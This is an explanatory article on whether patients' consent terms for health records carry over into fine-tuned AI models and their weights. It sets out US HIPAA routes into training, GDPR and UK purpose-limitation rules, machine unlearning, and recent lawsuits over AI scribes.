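# Whether patient consent can follow health data into fine-tuned models and their weights

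## What patients agree to and what training does with their records

Hospitals, researchers and software companies train artificial intelligence models on patient records. These models draft clinical letters, predict complications or answer doctors' questions. Patients often set terms for this reuse or accept terms that someone else wrote. The terms may, for example, allow only research on one disease, by one group of users, for a fixed number of years, and give patients the right to withdraw. They concern records, but a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights (or parameters), that are learned in training and used to compute every output. Whether a patient's terms also apply to those weights is a question of law, technology and medical ethics.

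In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants a model to draft letters for every ward. It downloads an open-weight language model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run and alter, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, specific dataset. The dataset is 40,000 of the hospital's own discharge letters, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home. One letter is about a woman who agreed to the use of her records only for diabetes research. A year after the training run, she withdraws her consent. The hospital can delete her letter from its database the same afternoon, but the model trained on it stays in use.

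### Four kinds of permission

"Consent" can mean several different legal acts, and the woman's form could record any of them. Informed consent to research is the most demanding. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires investigators to explain a study's purposes and how long participation will last, and to tell people that they may stop at any time without penalty. If the study collects identifiable information, the form must either warn that researchers might remove the identifiers and then reuse or share the data without asking again, or promise that they will not. The words "diabetes research only" restrict reuse much less if the same form includes that warning. An ethics committee can also waive consent if, among other conditions, the research carries minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead otherwise.

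According to HHS, the US health department, organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may ask for a patient's consent before using protected health information (identifiable health information they hold) for treatment, payment or health care operations, but they don't have to. For uses the law does not otherwise allow, they need an *authorization*, a detailed document that must describe the information, identify who may disclose and receive it, carry an expiration date and, in some cases, state the purpose. An ordinary consent signature is not enough unless it meets the same requirements. Whether a hospital needs authorization to train a model on patient records therefore depends largely on whether the training counts as part of its operations.

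Apps and online therapy services often rely on users clicking "I agree" to terms of service that few of them read or understand. Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, call this the weakest of the arrangements they compare, and want a separate opt-in for training. They cite reporting by *STAT News* which suggested that Lyra Health, a mental health company that serves employers, used de-identified therapy transcripts to develop a chatbot. An employee who dislikes the terms of such a service can only accept them or go without the care. Larrauri and colleagues also see limits in research consent, which documents that someone disclosed the information but not whether the patient understood it.

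The law often does not require patients' consent. Tom, Keane and colleagues noted in *Protecting Data Privacy in the Age of AI-Enabled Ophthalmology* (2020) that research ethics authorities in many countries require no individual consent for retrospective studies of de-identified records, and that most clinical research on eye disease was done this way. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of several legal grounds for processing personal data. A research body may instead rely on a task in the public interest or on its own legitimate interests, but it must also meet a further condition because the data concern health.

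The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, distinguishes two kinds of consent in its April 2026 consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. Consent to take part in research protects a person's dignity and integrity, while consent to data processing serves as the legal ground for that processing. A patient may have given the first kind while the hospital relies on a different legal ground to process her data. Even then, an organisation that commits to consent as a safeguard must keep to what the patient agreed, according to a footnote in the draft.

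### Scope, purpose and withdrawal

The consent scope is the set of purposes, users and dates a patient agreed to. It can be narrow, like the woman's, or wide. The EDPB accepts *broad consent* to an area of research such as oncology when the projects can't yet be named, but it rejects a form that mentions only "scientific research". The alternative is *dynamic consent*, in which researchers ask the patient again about each new project.

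The EDPB's worked example of broad consent is a network of university hospitals that pools data from treatment. Patients agree to research in listed medical disciplines, an ethics committee reviews every project, and the network must ask patients again if it adds a discipline. The EDPB's plain-language summary, *Scientific research* (2026), describes this consent as valid for five years. Under the full draft, the hospitals may not add new treatment data after five years without asking again, but they may keep using the data they already hold for a further specified period.

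Purpose limitation forbids an organisation from using data collected for one purpose for another that is incompatible with it. The GDPR makes this a general principle, though with a generous presumption in favour of scientific research. The duty applies even where nobody asked the patient anything, so it matters a great deal for records that enter training without consent.

Withdrawing consent mostly affects later processing. Under the GDPR, as the EDPB summarises it, whatever the hospital lawfully did on the basis of consent before the withdrawal stays lawful. The hospital must then stop the processing concerned and, if it has no other ground for keeping the data, delete or anonymise them. These rules suit a database well. But if the training run was lawful and is over, and the letter is gone, the remaining dispute is whether running the model still counts as processing the woman's data.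 Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, argue that hospitals should expect this situation, particularly with models trained on records that span many years of patients' lives.

### Four states of a record

The letter is identifiable when it leaves the ward because it carries the woman's name, date of birth and hospital number. If the hospital replaces these with a code and keeps the key elsewhere, the letter becomes *pseudonymised*. Anyone with the key can still identify her, and the letter remains personal data for the hospital under the GDPR.

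In US law, health data are *de-identified* when they meet HIPAA's standard for removing identity, and HIPAA's rules then no longer apply to them. In European law, information is *anonymous* when no one can identify the person it describes by means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR does not apply to it. Data that meet the US standard may not meet the European one. One way to de-identify data under HIPAA is to remove 18 listed identifiers. A letter about a woman with diabetes and a very rare inherited disorder might lose all 18 and still point to one person in the district, and a European regulator would probably not call that letter anonymous.

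The EDPB warns organisations not to let people believe their data will be anonymous when researchers will receive pseudonymised data. It also expects organisations to explain beforehand that nobody can retrieve an individual's data from an aggregated dataset after anonymisation. Anonymisation protects the woman from exposure, but it also means her withdrawal can't be honoured in practice, because no one can find her letter any more.

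All these terms describe what goes into training. As Porter and colleagues point out, de-identification works on the raw records. It does not change what a model has already learned from them.

### What fine-tuning does with a discharge letter

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning uses the letters as a supply of correct answers. Suppose the woman's letter contains the phrase "discharged on metformin", metformin being a common diabetes drug. The training software feeds in the text up to "discharged on" and reads off the probability that the model assigns to "metformin": 2%, say. The *loss* at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability, $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$. It would be zero if the model had been certain of the right word. The loss for the whole letter is the sum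 over its tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, often billions of them. The software next works out, for each weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. This list of slopes is the gradient, $\nabla \ell$. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice the software averages the gradients of a batch $B$ of letters before it takes the step, which in its simplest form is

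$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

with $\eta$ a small number that sets the step size. Afterwards the model might give "metformin" 2.1%. With 32 letters to a batch, one pass through the 40,000 takes 1,250 steps. The woman's letter contributes directly to one of them. It also affects every later step, since each starts from weights that her letter has already nudged.

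No part of the finished file corresponds to her letter the way a row in a database would. Her letter shifted a great many numbers by tiny amounts, and those shifts are blended with the shifts from 39,999 other letters. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that no one can cleanly locate and delete a single training example in a model's weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, similarly states that true removal often requires changing all the weights. The letter may still be recoverable, because models also memorize part of their training data, sometimes almost word for word. Researchers have to measure how much clinical text they retain.

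Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the base model. With an *adapter*, the hospital freezes the base model and trains a small separate set of weights on top of it. In one common design, low-rank adaptation, the model computes with $W + BA$, where $W$ is a frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and $B$ (here a matrix, no longer a batch) and $A$ are thin matrices measuring 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers, and $A$ and $B$ together hold about 65,500. What the model learned from the letters is stored in the thin matrices, so the hospital can recover the original base model by deleting them. But if all 40,000 letters trained one adapter, a single patient's contribution is blended with the others, and deleting the adapter removes everyone's.

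A *retrieval system* can leave the model's weights unchanged. The letters stay in a searchable store, and when a doctor asks a question, the software finds the relevant ones and adds passages from them to the model's input. Porter and colleagues write that removing a patient then mostly means deleting documents, and they prefer this design for consent-sensitive data where it performs well enough in the clinic. They add that prompt histories and retrieval logs may still need review. The base model may also need it, since it was trained on its developer's data before the hospital downloaded it.

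### Three meanings of "consent follows the data"

Someone who says that consent should follow the data into a model may want to limit what others can recover from the weights, how much the record has influenced the model, or what the finished model is used for. The woman in the example has a stake in all three. She trusted the hospital to keep her letter confidential, which concerns what others can recover. The words "diabetes research only" most naturally limit what the model is used for. Her withdrawal is harder to interpret. She may only want the letter deleted, or she may want the model to be as if it had never been trained on it.

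The most familiar worry is that someone could recover a patient's information by querying the model or examining its weights. Tom and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had traditionally not regarded weights as private, and warned that a large model trained on few examples can memorize those examples.

Influence is the difference her letter made to the weights, whether or not anyone can recover the letter. The natural way to measure it is to compare the model with one trained on only the other 39,999 letters. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, insist on that comparison and argue that a model's failure to give certain answers is not evidence that the influence is gone. They imagine a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. The model may stop answering the questions in that set but still solve other hard problems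 because of what it learned from the solutions. Similarly, the hospital's model might never reproduce a line of the woman's letter but still draft diabetes letters very slightly better because of it. One letter in 40,000 will usually matter little, but a thousand withdrawals, or one letter about a disease that no other letter mentions, could matter a good deal more.

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives the example of a university hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer recordings of their speech so that researchers can build a model that detects depression. In the example, both the recordings and the model's weights are anonymous. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which uses it to screen applicants over the telephone. This exposes none of the volunteers, but it goes against the purpose for which they gave their recordings. The people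 harmed may be strangers who never gave any data, so the complaint is different from a breach of confidence, and testing the model for leaks cannot address it.

Retraining a model without a patient's record can also leave information about her in the model. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like him, because models generalise from the rest of their training data. Similarly, a hospital could retrain without the woman's letter but keep her sister's, which mentions a sibling with diabetes and a rare disorder. Her own record would no longer influence the model, but it could still learn about her conditions from her sister's letter. A contract limiting the model to diabetes research would comply with the wording of her consent form, but would still leave a diabetes researcher free to try to extract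 her letter from the weights.

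## How US health privacy law lets records into training

If the hospital in the example is American, HIPAA governs what it may do with the 40,000 discharge letters, and the patients' consent to model training is rarely decisive. Under the current rule, as given in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026), a hospital or a vendor working for it may use or disclose protected health information (PHI) only if the regulations permit it. They permit at least five routes by which the letters can reach a training run, and only one requires the woman's signature.

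### Five routes into a training run

The easiest route is *health care operations*, HIPAA's term for the work of running a hospital. The definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Part 164 Subpart E* (2018), includes quality improvement and general administration. A model that drafts letters for the hospital's own wards fits reasonably well. It fits less well if the hospital mainly wants to publish a study of how well such models write, because a quality-improvement study counts as research instead of operations when its primary purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge. The same training run on the same letters may or may not need a board's approval, depending on the hospital's main purpose.

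The hospital can still use the woman's records this way, because her form limited only research and the hospital is not doing research. She could have asked it to restrict its operational uses as well, but it can turn down nearly every such request. If it agrees to one, it must keep to the restriction under the Code of Federal Regulations (*45 CFR § 164.502*, 2010). The hospital must also use no more information than the task needs. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations), bars it from using an entire medical record without a specific justification. A letter-drafting model plausibly needs whole letters, but the hospital would find it harder to justify including every scan and blood test since 1998.

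Authorization is the route on which her terms count, because the form specifies who can receive her records and for what purpose. She can later revoke it, though perhaps too late to affect a finished model. A hospital is least likely to take this route for 40,000 letters, because staff would have to trace every patient, including some who have moved or died, and the patients who reply may differ from those who don't in ways that skew the model. For research, the hospital can also write "none" on the form instead of giving an end date.

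Researchers who can't practicably collect signed authorizations may ask an ethics board or a privacy board to waive them under the Code of Federal Regulations (*45 CFR § 164.512*, 2020). The conditions resemble those for waiving research consent, but here it is the risk to privacy that must be minimal, and the researchers must need the identifiable records. They must also give the board a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them at the earliest opportunity. A plan that covers only deleting the records may not be enough, because if the model has memorized names from them, the researchers will still hold some of the identifiers they promised to destroy. The criteria don't address what a patient wrote on an earlier form, although a board could give some weight to words such as "diabetes research only".

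A *limited data set* is patient data from which the hospital has removed names, street addresses, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and a dozen other direct identifiers. It may still include dates, towns and zip codes, and it is still PHI. A recipient may use it only for research, public health or health care operations, and must first sign a data use agreement that states the permitted uses and users and forbids any attempt to identify or contact the patients. The recipient must also bind its agents to the same conditions. These contractual limits follow the data, but the hospital and the recipient choose them, and the patient is not a party to the agreement.

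The last route is through a vendor. Under HIPAA, a company that handles PHI on a hospital's behalf is a *business associate*, and its contract with the hospital sets what it may do. It may fine-tune a model for the hospital, because that is the hospital's own work. It may also combine records from several hospitals for analyses that relate to their operations, which *45 CFR § 164.502* (2019) calls data aggregation. A vendor that pools the letters of ten hospitals to train one model for all ten might rely on this provision. If it then sells the model to an eleventh, its case for relying on the provision is much weaker, because the analysis no longer serves only the hospitals that supplied the records. Vendors can avoid this problem with a contract clause that lets them de-identify the records and keep the result. HIPAA does not restrict what they then train on the de-identified data.

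### How de-identification ends the patient's terms

A hospital or vendor can meet HIPAA's de-identification standard in either of two ways. One, often called safe harbor, requires it to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient, her relatives, her employer and members of her household, such as names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, voice prints and full-face photographs. It may keep only the year from a date. It may keep at most the first three digits of a zip code, and only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It must group ages of 90 and above into a single category. The last of the 18 kinds is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

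The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. In its 2012 guidance, HHS interpreted "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge about the data in hand. A hospital does not have it merely because its staff have read studies of re-identification. By the same reasoning, knowing in general that language models memorize text would probably not count.

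Removing identifiers from a table of laboratory results is fairly mechanical because the column headings show which fields contain them. A discharge letter is harder because identifying details can appear anywhere in the text, such as a mention that the patient's husband runs the only bakery in a named village.

Under *expert determination*, a person with suitable statistical knowledge judges the risk of identification instead of relying on the list. The expert must conclude that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. According to the Network for Public Health Law (2020), no uniform standard defines "very small", and the regulations set no time limit on a determination. Some experts add a time limit anyway because risks change.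 The result also depends on the recipient, so an expert might accept letters for use by six engineers on a locked-down server but reject the same letters for release on the internet.

Once the letters pass either test, they are no longer PHI, and HIPAA no longer covers them. Every limit that HIPAA lets the woman set, whether an agreed restriction or the purpose or end date in an authorization, covers only the use or disclosure of PHI, so it stops applying too. The hospital does not need her permission to de-identify the letters, because the regulations count creating de-identified data as part of health care operations. It may also give identifiable letters to a vendor for de-identification, even if the hospital itself does not plan to use the result.

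This reasoning has one gap, because de-identifying a letter is itself a use of PHI. If the hospital had agreed to use the woman's records only for her care and diabetes research, removing the identifiers from her letter for a general training set would arguably break that agreement before the exemption took effect. Few patients will have such an agreement, for the reason already given.

The regulations also allow the hospital to label each de-identified letter with a code that links it to the patient, provided that the hospital does not derive the code from information about her or reveal how to reverse it. If she withdraws consent, the hospital could use the code to find her letter and leave it out of the next training run. HIPAA does not require the hospital to keep such a code, and a vendor that received the letters without the key could not find her letter on its own.

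### Whether weights can be protected health information

Suppose the hospital skips de-identification and fine-tunes a model on the letters as they are, names included, as part of its operations. Another hospital then asks for a copy of the weights. If the weights are PHI, sending them is a disclosure, and the hospital needs a legal basis for it, just as it did for the letters. It might also have to notify thousands of patients if someone stole the weights. If the weights are not PHI, HIPAA does not restrict what either hospital does with them.

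As of July 2026, the text of the de-identification rule does not mention models or weights. The closest thing to an official position on them by December 2026 appears to be a remark in HHS's January 2025 proposal to revise HIPAA's security rule. HHS wrote that the HIPAA rules protect electronic PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a regulated organisation maintains. It thus accepted that a model can contain PHI but gave no test for deciding when one does.

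The definition of protected health information (PHI) supports arguments in both directions. PHI is health information, in any form or medium, that identifies a person or that someone could reasonably be expected to use to identify them. If entering a patient's name makes the model produce her diagnosis, the model's weights contain that pair of facts, and their unusual format makes no legal difference. But most of what the model learns in fine-tuning is general, such as that the letters it trains on list drugs near the end, or that metformin often follows a mention of diabetes. If training on identifiable charts were enough to make a model PHI, a risk score with a dozen coefficients fitted to such charts would also be PHI, and researchers routinely publish such scores.

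The more convincing reading, which lies between these, is that weights are PHI if and only if someone could reasonably recover identifiable information from them. On this reading, the influence of the woman's letter on the weights matters under HIPAA only if someone could reasonably recover the letter, or something identifying in it.

A hospital that wanted to clear its weights for release would have trouble with the removal method, since nobody can find and delete names among billions of numbers. Expert determination suits a model better because an expert could try to extract patient details and judge the risk for a particular recipient. For example, doctors who can only request a draft letter have fewer ways to attack the model than a stranger who has downloaded it.

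### *Dinerstein v. Google*

Matt Dinerstein, who stayed at the University of Chicago's hospital twice in 2015, tested in court whether the hospital's promises bound it when it supplied records for training. The university later gave Google several years of patient records for research on models that predict events such as readmission. Google's researchers said the records were de-identified except for dates of service, and that they included free-text notes. Records with those dates could not have passed the removal method, so the transfer needed another legal basis. The agreement barred Google from trying to identify patients. In return for the records, the university received a perpetual licence to use the trained models for its own research.

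Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so Dinerstein brought a proposed class action under Illinois law in 2019. His claims included breach of contract, consumer fraud and invasion of privacy. The contract claim relied on the hospital's admission form and privacy notice, which promised to follow privacy law. He argued that the university had in effect sold his records, which HIPAA forbids without authorization, and that Google could match the dates of his stays with location data from his phone.

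The district court dismissed the case in September 2020 without relying on the records being de-identified. It found it plausible that the university had broken its promise, because a licence to the trained models could count as payment for the records, but it rejected the contract claim because Dinerstein had not shown any economic loss. In July 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on the different ground that he had no standing, which in federal court requires a concrete injury. He did not allege that Google had identified him or tried to, and the court considered the risk of this happening too speculative.

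Because the appeals court decided the case on standing alone, it never ruled on whether the transfer broke HIPAA or the hospital's promise. Neither court decided whether a patient's terms can limit a model after training. The district court's reasoning about the licence is still the most useful part of the case for patients, because it treats a trained model as something of value that a hospital can receive in exchange for their records. But a patient like the woman in the example would face the same difficulty as Dinerstein. If a model goes against her wishes but reveals nothing about her, a federal court may not recognise any injury.

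### Lawsuits over recorded visits

More recent suits rely on laws that set fixed damages for unlawfully recording a conversation, so patients have less need to prove a financial loss. The suits concern *ambient scribes*, software that records a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note, particularly the one sold by Abridge, a Pittsburgh company. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, and patients can claim $5,000 per violation. With some exceptions, the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act separately requires written authorization before a provider discloses identifiable medical information to outsiders.

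Jose Saucedo sued the San Diego health system Sharp HealthCare in state court in November 2025. He says he learned only from his medical notes that a clinic had recorded his July appointment. The complaint, as described by de Marco (2025) in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, alleges that the software automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". It also says that the clinic apologised and told Saucedo the audio could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month, and it estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

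De Marco does not mention any claim that Abridge trained on the audio. Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and an order that stops Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. ArcaMax reported that Sharp called patient safety and privacy its "top priorities" and said it could not comment on pending litigation.

A federal complaint from April 2026 against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, does mention training. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges violations of both California laws and the federal Wiretap Act, among other claims. It alleges "upon information and belief", meaning without direct evidence so far, that people connected with Abridge could use recordings for purposes including "model improvement". The complaint asks the court to make the defendants destroy unlawfully obtained recordings and data.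 It does not ask for any model to be deleted or retrained, and it does not name Abridge as a defendant. Even if the plaintiffs won everything they requested, any weights Abridge had already trained would not change.

A parent has sued Dayton Children's Hospital in federal court in Ohio over the alleged use of patient recordings to train AI. Van Alstin reported the case in November 2026 in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. The parent alleges that the hospital let Abridge take recordings to Abridge's own servers and use them to improve its products. The parent's two children received care at the hospital, including mental health services, and the parent says nobody told the family that the tool was in use. The suit also alleges that the hospital sometimes sought consent to record without mentioning training. The plaintiffs want damages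 and a ban on the hospital's use of the tool. The hospital said it "strongly" disputes the allegations and described its tools as secure and HIPAA-compliant.

A Pennsylvania class action involving Abridge and the Pittsburgh hospital group Allegheny Health Network alleges that providers' use of AI breaks the state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). Pennsylvania, like California, generally requires everyone's consent to a recording.

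Complying with HIPAA may not protect the hospitals. After the Sutter filing, the law firm Alston & Bird warned health systems that state recording and privacy laws may require consent that HIPAA does not. Courts have also treated a vendor's freedom to train on recordings as relevant to whether the recording was lawful. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) describes *Ambriz v. Google*, a February 2025 decision in which a federal judge held that an AI voice provider can count as a third-party wiretapper if it has the "capability" to use the calls for its own benefit. A provider without that capability is more like a tool of the company using it, such as a tape recorder.

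WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that another court applied the same test to a company that answered pizza orders for Domino's and allegedly used the calls to improve its AI. A third court applied it to the call-analysis company Invoca, according to Holland & Knight (2026). These decisions came at an early stage, when judges ask only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. They also concerned telephone calls. If courts extend the test to examination rooms, a contract clause that lets a vendor train its AI could create liability even if the vendor never does so.

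The federal claims look weaker. Federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation agrees, and the doctor is a party. An exception applies when someone intercepts a conversation to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026) explains that in a March 2026 case about a hospital group's website, a judge in Washington State required plaintiffs to plausibly allege that the party recorded specifically to commit a separate wrong. Holland & Knight also report that a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a Wiretap Act claim against a dental company and its telephone provider in January. Ohio also allows recording with one party's consent, so the Dayton plaintiffs may have a harder case than the Californians, even though they allege more about training.

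Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said that consent to recording should be separate from the usual paperwork and that patients should be able to withdraw it. EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) reproduces her comments. Such consent would have given Saucedo a choice before his appointment.

### What patients can find out afterwards

Saucedo found out from his own notes, but a patient who wants to hear the recording itself may have no right to it. Gail Raphael asked the Vancouver Clinic in Washington State for the audio of a March 2026 telehealth visit, which an AI scribe had processed. A judge ruled against her, holding that the audio served administrative purposes and resembled a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The association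 had supported the clinic.

The dispute was about access, not training. But if other courts follow the ruling, a patient could struggle to learn what a vendor received from her visit. Without knowing that, she can hardly judge whether later uses followed the terms of her consent.

On November 5, 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced that unnamed individuals had entered radiology patients' information into AI tools for research without the patients' permission and against its own policies. Stempniak's *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* lists medical record numbers, dates and diagnoses among the information, which did not include names, addresses or Social Security numbers. Leaving those out doesn't make the data anonymous under HIPAA, because medical record numbers are also on its list of 18 identifiers. A limited data set cannot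 contain them either.

Weill Cornell suspended the research and asked for all the data involved to be deleted. It said it had found no evidence of misuse or unauthorised access. Stempniak's report does not mention a trained model.

### State laws that reach further

Some states attach conditions to data that HIPAA no longer covers. California's AB 713, a 2020 law, applies to contracts for the sale or licensing of de-identified patient information if one of the parties lives or does business in the state. The contract must state that the data include de-identified patient information and that the law prohibits re-identification. It must also forbid the buyer from passing the data to anyone who has not accepted the same or stricter restrictions. A business that sells or discloses such data must say so in its privacy policy and name the HIPAA de-identification method it used.

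If the hospital in the example were in California and licensed its de-identified letters to a developer, these terms would bind each company that received them. They would protect the woman from anyone who tried to work out which letter was hers. But the legislature set the terms, not the woman, so the developer could still train a model for any purpose. The law also does not specify whether passing on the model's weights counts as passing on the data. Another California law, AB 1008, addresses personal information inside AI systems more directly.

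Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers many companies that HIPAA does not, such as the makers of consumer health apps. A company must get consent to collect more health data than it needs to provide a requested service, and separate consent to share the data. The person can withdraw consent and demand deletion, and the company must pass the demand on to everyone it shared the data with. People can sue over violations of the act under the state's consumer protection law.

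The act exempts PHI and data that meet HIPAA's de-identification standard, so it would not help the woman with her discharge letter. It could help her with a blood sugar diary she kept in an app. The app's developer would have to tell her and get her consent before training a model on the diary for a purpose it had not disclosed. If she later asked for deletion, the developer would have to remove her data from its whole network, including archives and backups. The act does not mention models the developer has already trained.

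## Purpose limits on training in Europe and the UK

If the hospital in the example is in Europe, the discharge letters remain personal data even after it replaces names with codes. The hospital must therefore show that training a model fits the purpose for which it collected the letters. The woman's signature may matter little here, because European hospitals often rely on a legal ground other than consent. Her words "diabetes research only" may still bind the hospital through medical confidentiality or a study's ethics approval.

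### Testing a new purpose

The GDPR's purpose limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(b), bars new uses of personal data that are incompatible with the original purpose. The hospital wrote its letters to treat patients and inform their family doctors, so training a model is a new purpose. The hospital may train the model if the patients consent or a suitable law authorises it. Otherwise it must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which lists five factors but gives no formula for weighing them.

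The first factor is the link between the old purpose and the new one, which is close if the model will draft letters on the hospital's own wards. The second is the context in which the hospital collected the data, including what patients would reasonably expect. Most would expect a hospital to improve its paperwork, but fewer would expect their letters to train a model, and the woman put a limit in writing. The third is the nature of the data, which counts against the hospital because health data get special protection. The fourth is the possible consequences for patients, which are slight if the model stays inside the hospital and reveals nothing, but serious if it leaks diagnoses. The fifth is safeguards, such as replacing names with codes before training, which count in the hospital's favour. The hospital would probably pass if it used the model to draft its own letters, but would probably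 fail if it trained the model for an insurer to screen applicants, because that use has no link to care and could harm people.

Scientific research does not have to pass this test, because Article 5(1)(b) treats it as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation adopts the safeguards in Article 89. These require the organisation to use no more data than the research needs, pseudonymise them where it can, and use data that no longer identify anyone if the research allows it. Under the GDPR's preamble, "scientific research" should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work.

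American and European hospitals therefore have opposite incentives when labelling a training run. Under HIPAA, a hospital avoids the authorization and waiver rules by calling the run part of its operations. Under the GDPR, a hospital avoids the compatibility test by calling the same run research. It can make a good case that a study of whether language models write safe discharge letters is research, but the case is weaker if it is building a tool for the wards with no research question and nothing to publish.

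### The extra condition for health data

Processing that passes the purpose test must also satisfy Article 9, which prohibits processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers providing care and managing health services, if the processing is based on national or EU law and done by people bound to professional secrecy. This exception suits the letter-drafting tool. The research exception also needs a basis in national or EU law, and that law must include safeguards for patients. Member states may add further conditions.

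The same training run can therefore face different conditions in different countries. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals reuse their own treatment records for research and quality assurance without consent, but generally doesn't let them give the records to others. In France, hospitals that reuse records for research usually follow a standard method set by the data protection authority, which requires them to inform patients and let them object. A woman who had limited her consent to diabetes research could keep her letter out of a French study by objecting, while a German hospital might not need to ask her. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that will open health records to approved secondary users from 2029, should narrow some of these differences.

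### How a patient's own limit can bind

A patient's terms have most force when the hospital relies on consent as its legal basis. Broad consent comes from Recital 33 of the GDPR's preamble, which lets people agree to "certain areas of scientific research" if the researchers follow recognised ethical standards. Consent to diabetes research, for example, would not cover training a general letter-drafting model.

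Hospitals have good reasons not to rely on consent as their legal basis. Consent must be freely given, and a patient who depends on the hospital for treatment may not feel free to refuse. A public hospital can usually rely on its public task instead.

Doctors also owe patients a duty of confidentiality, which is separate from data protection law. In England this duty comes from case law, and doctors may assume that patients agree to have their information shared for their own care. For research with identifiable records, they generally need explicit consent or special approval under health service legislation. If a patient's consent form is the only thing that sets aside the duty, its wording limits what the hospital may do. Breaking the duty can also break data protection law, because the GDPR requires processing to comply with the law in general.

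Much like HIPAA, the English law of confidence does little to restrict the use of anonymised data. In *Source Informatics* (1999), a company wanted to buy anonymised prescription data from pharmacists. The Court of Appeal held that the pharmacists would not breach confidence by selling it, because the duty protects patients' privacy and the sale would not reveal anyone's identity. On that reasoning, a patient who can object to the use of a letter that identifies her has little ground to object once the letter is anonymised.

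The woman's limit on how her records are used may also bind researchers through an ethics committee. Researchers submit their protocol and consent forms for approval, and if the form limits the study to diabetes, a team that trains a general model on the records has gone beyond what the committee approved. The committee can withdraw its approval, and the team's employer can discipline the team. The woman can complain to both, but the approval is not a contract with her.

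### What the UK changed in 2025

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Key parts of the Act took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026). The Act moves broad consent from the GDPR's preamble into binding law. People can now validly consent to an area of scientific research if nobody could fully identify its purposes when consent was sought, if seeking consent this way meets recognised ethical standards, and if they can consent to only part of the research where its purposes allow. The Act also defines scientific research as anything that can "reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. This makes it easier in the UK for a company fine-tuning a model on hospital letters to claim that its work is scientific research.

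The Act keeps the rule that research is compatible with the original purpose, except for data that an organisation collected on the legal ground of consent. To reuse that data for a new research purpose, the organisation generally has to ask again. So if a British hospital had relied on the woman's GDPR consent to collect her data for diabetes research, it would generally have to ask her again before using the data to study another disease. If it had collected the same data under its public task, as hospitals mostly do, the research rule would apply, and data protection law would not require it to ask her.

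The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has planned new guidance on purpose limitation, as the trade association techUK noted in *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*.

### Foresight

The largest test of these rules so far is Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained on the records of most people in England. *Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier version trained on notes from two London hospital trusts and a public American dataset. Software picked out the medical concepts in the notes, and the model learned to predict which concept would come next.

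The national version is based on Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta. Like the letter-drafting model, it predicts tokens, but each token stands for a coded medical event, such as a diagnosis, an operation or a medicine. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports data on about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by the researchers Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, reports 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The researchers trained the model inside NHS England's secure data environment, a controlled computer system from which only checked outputs may leave. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but, according to NHS England, had no access to the data or the model.

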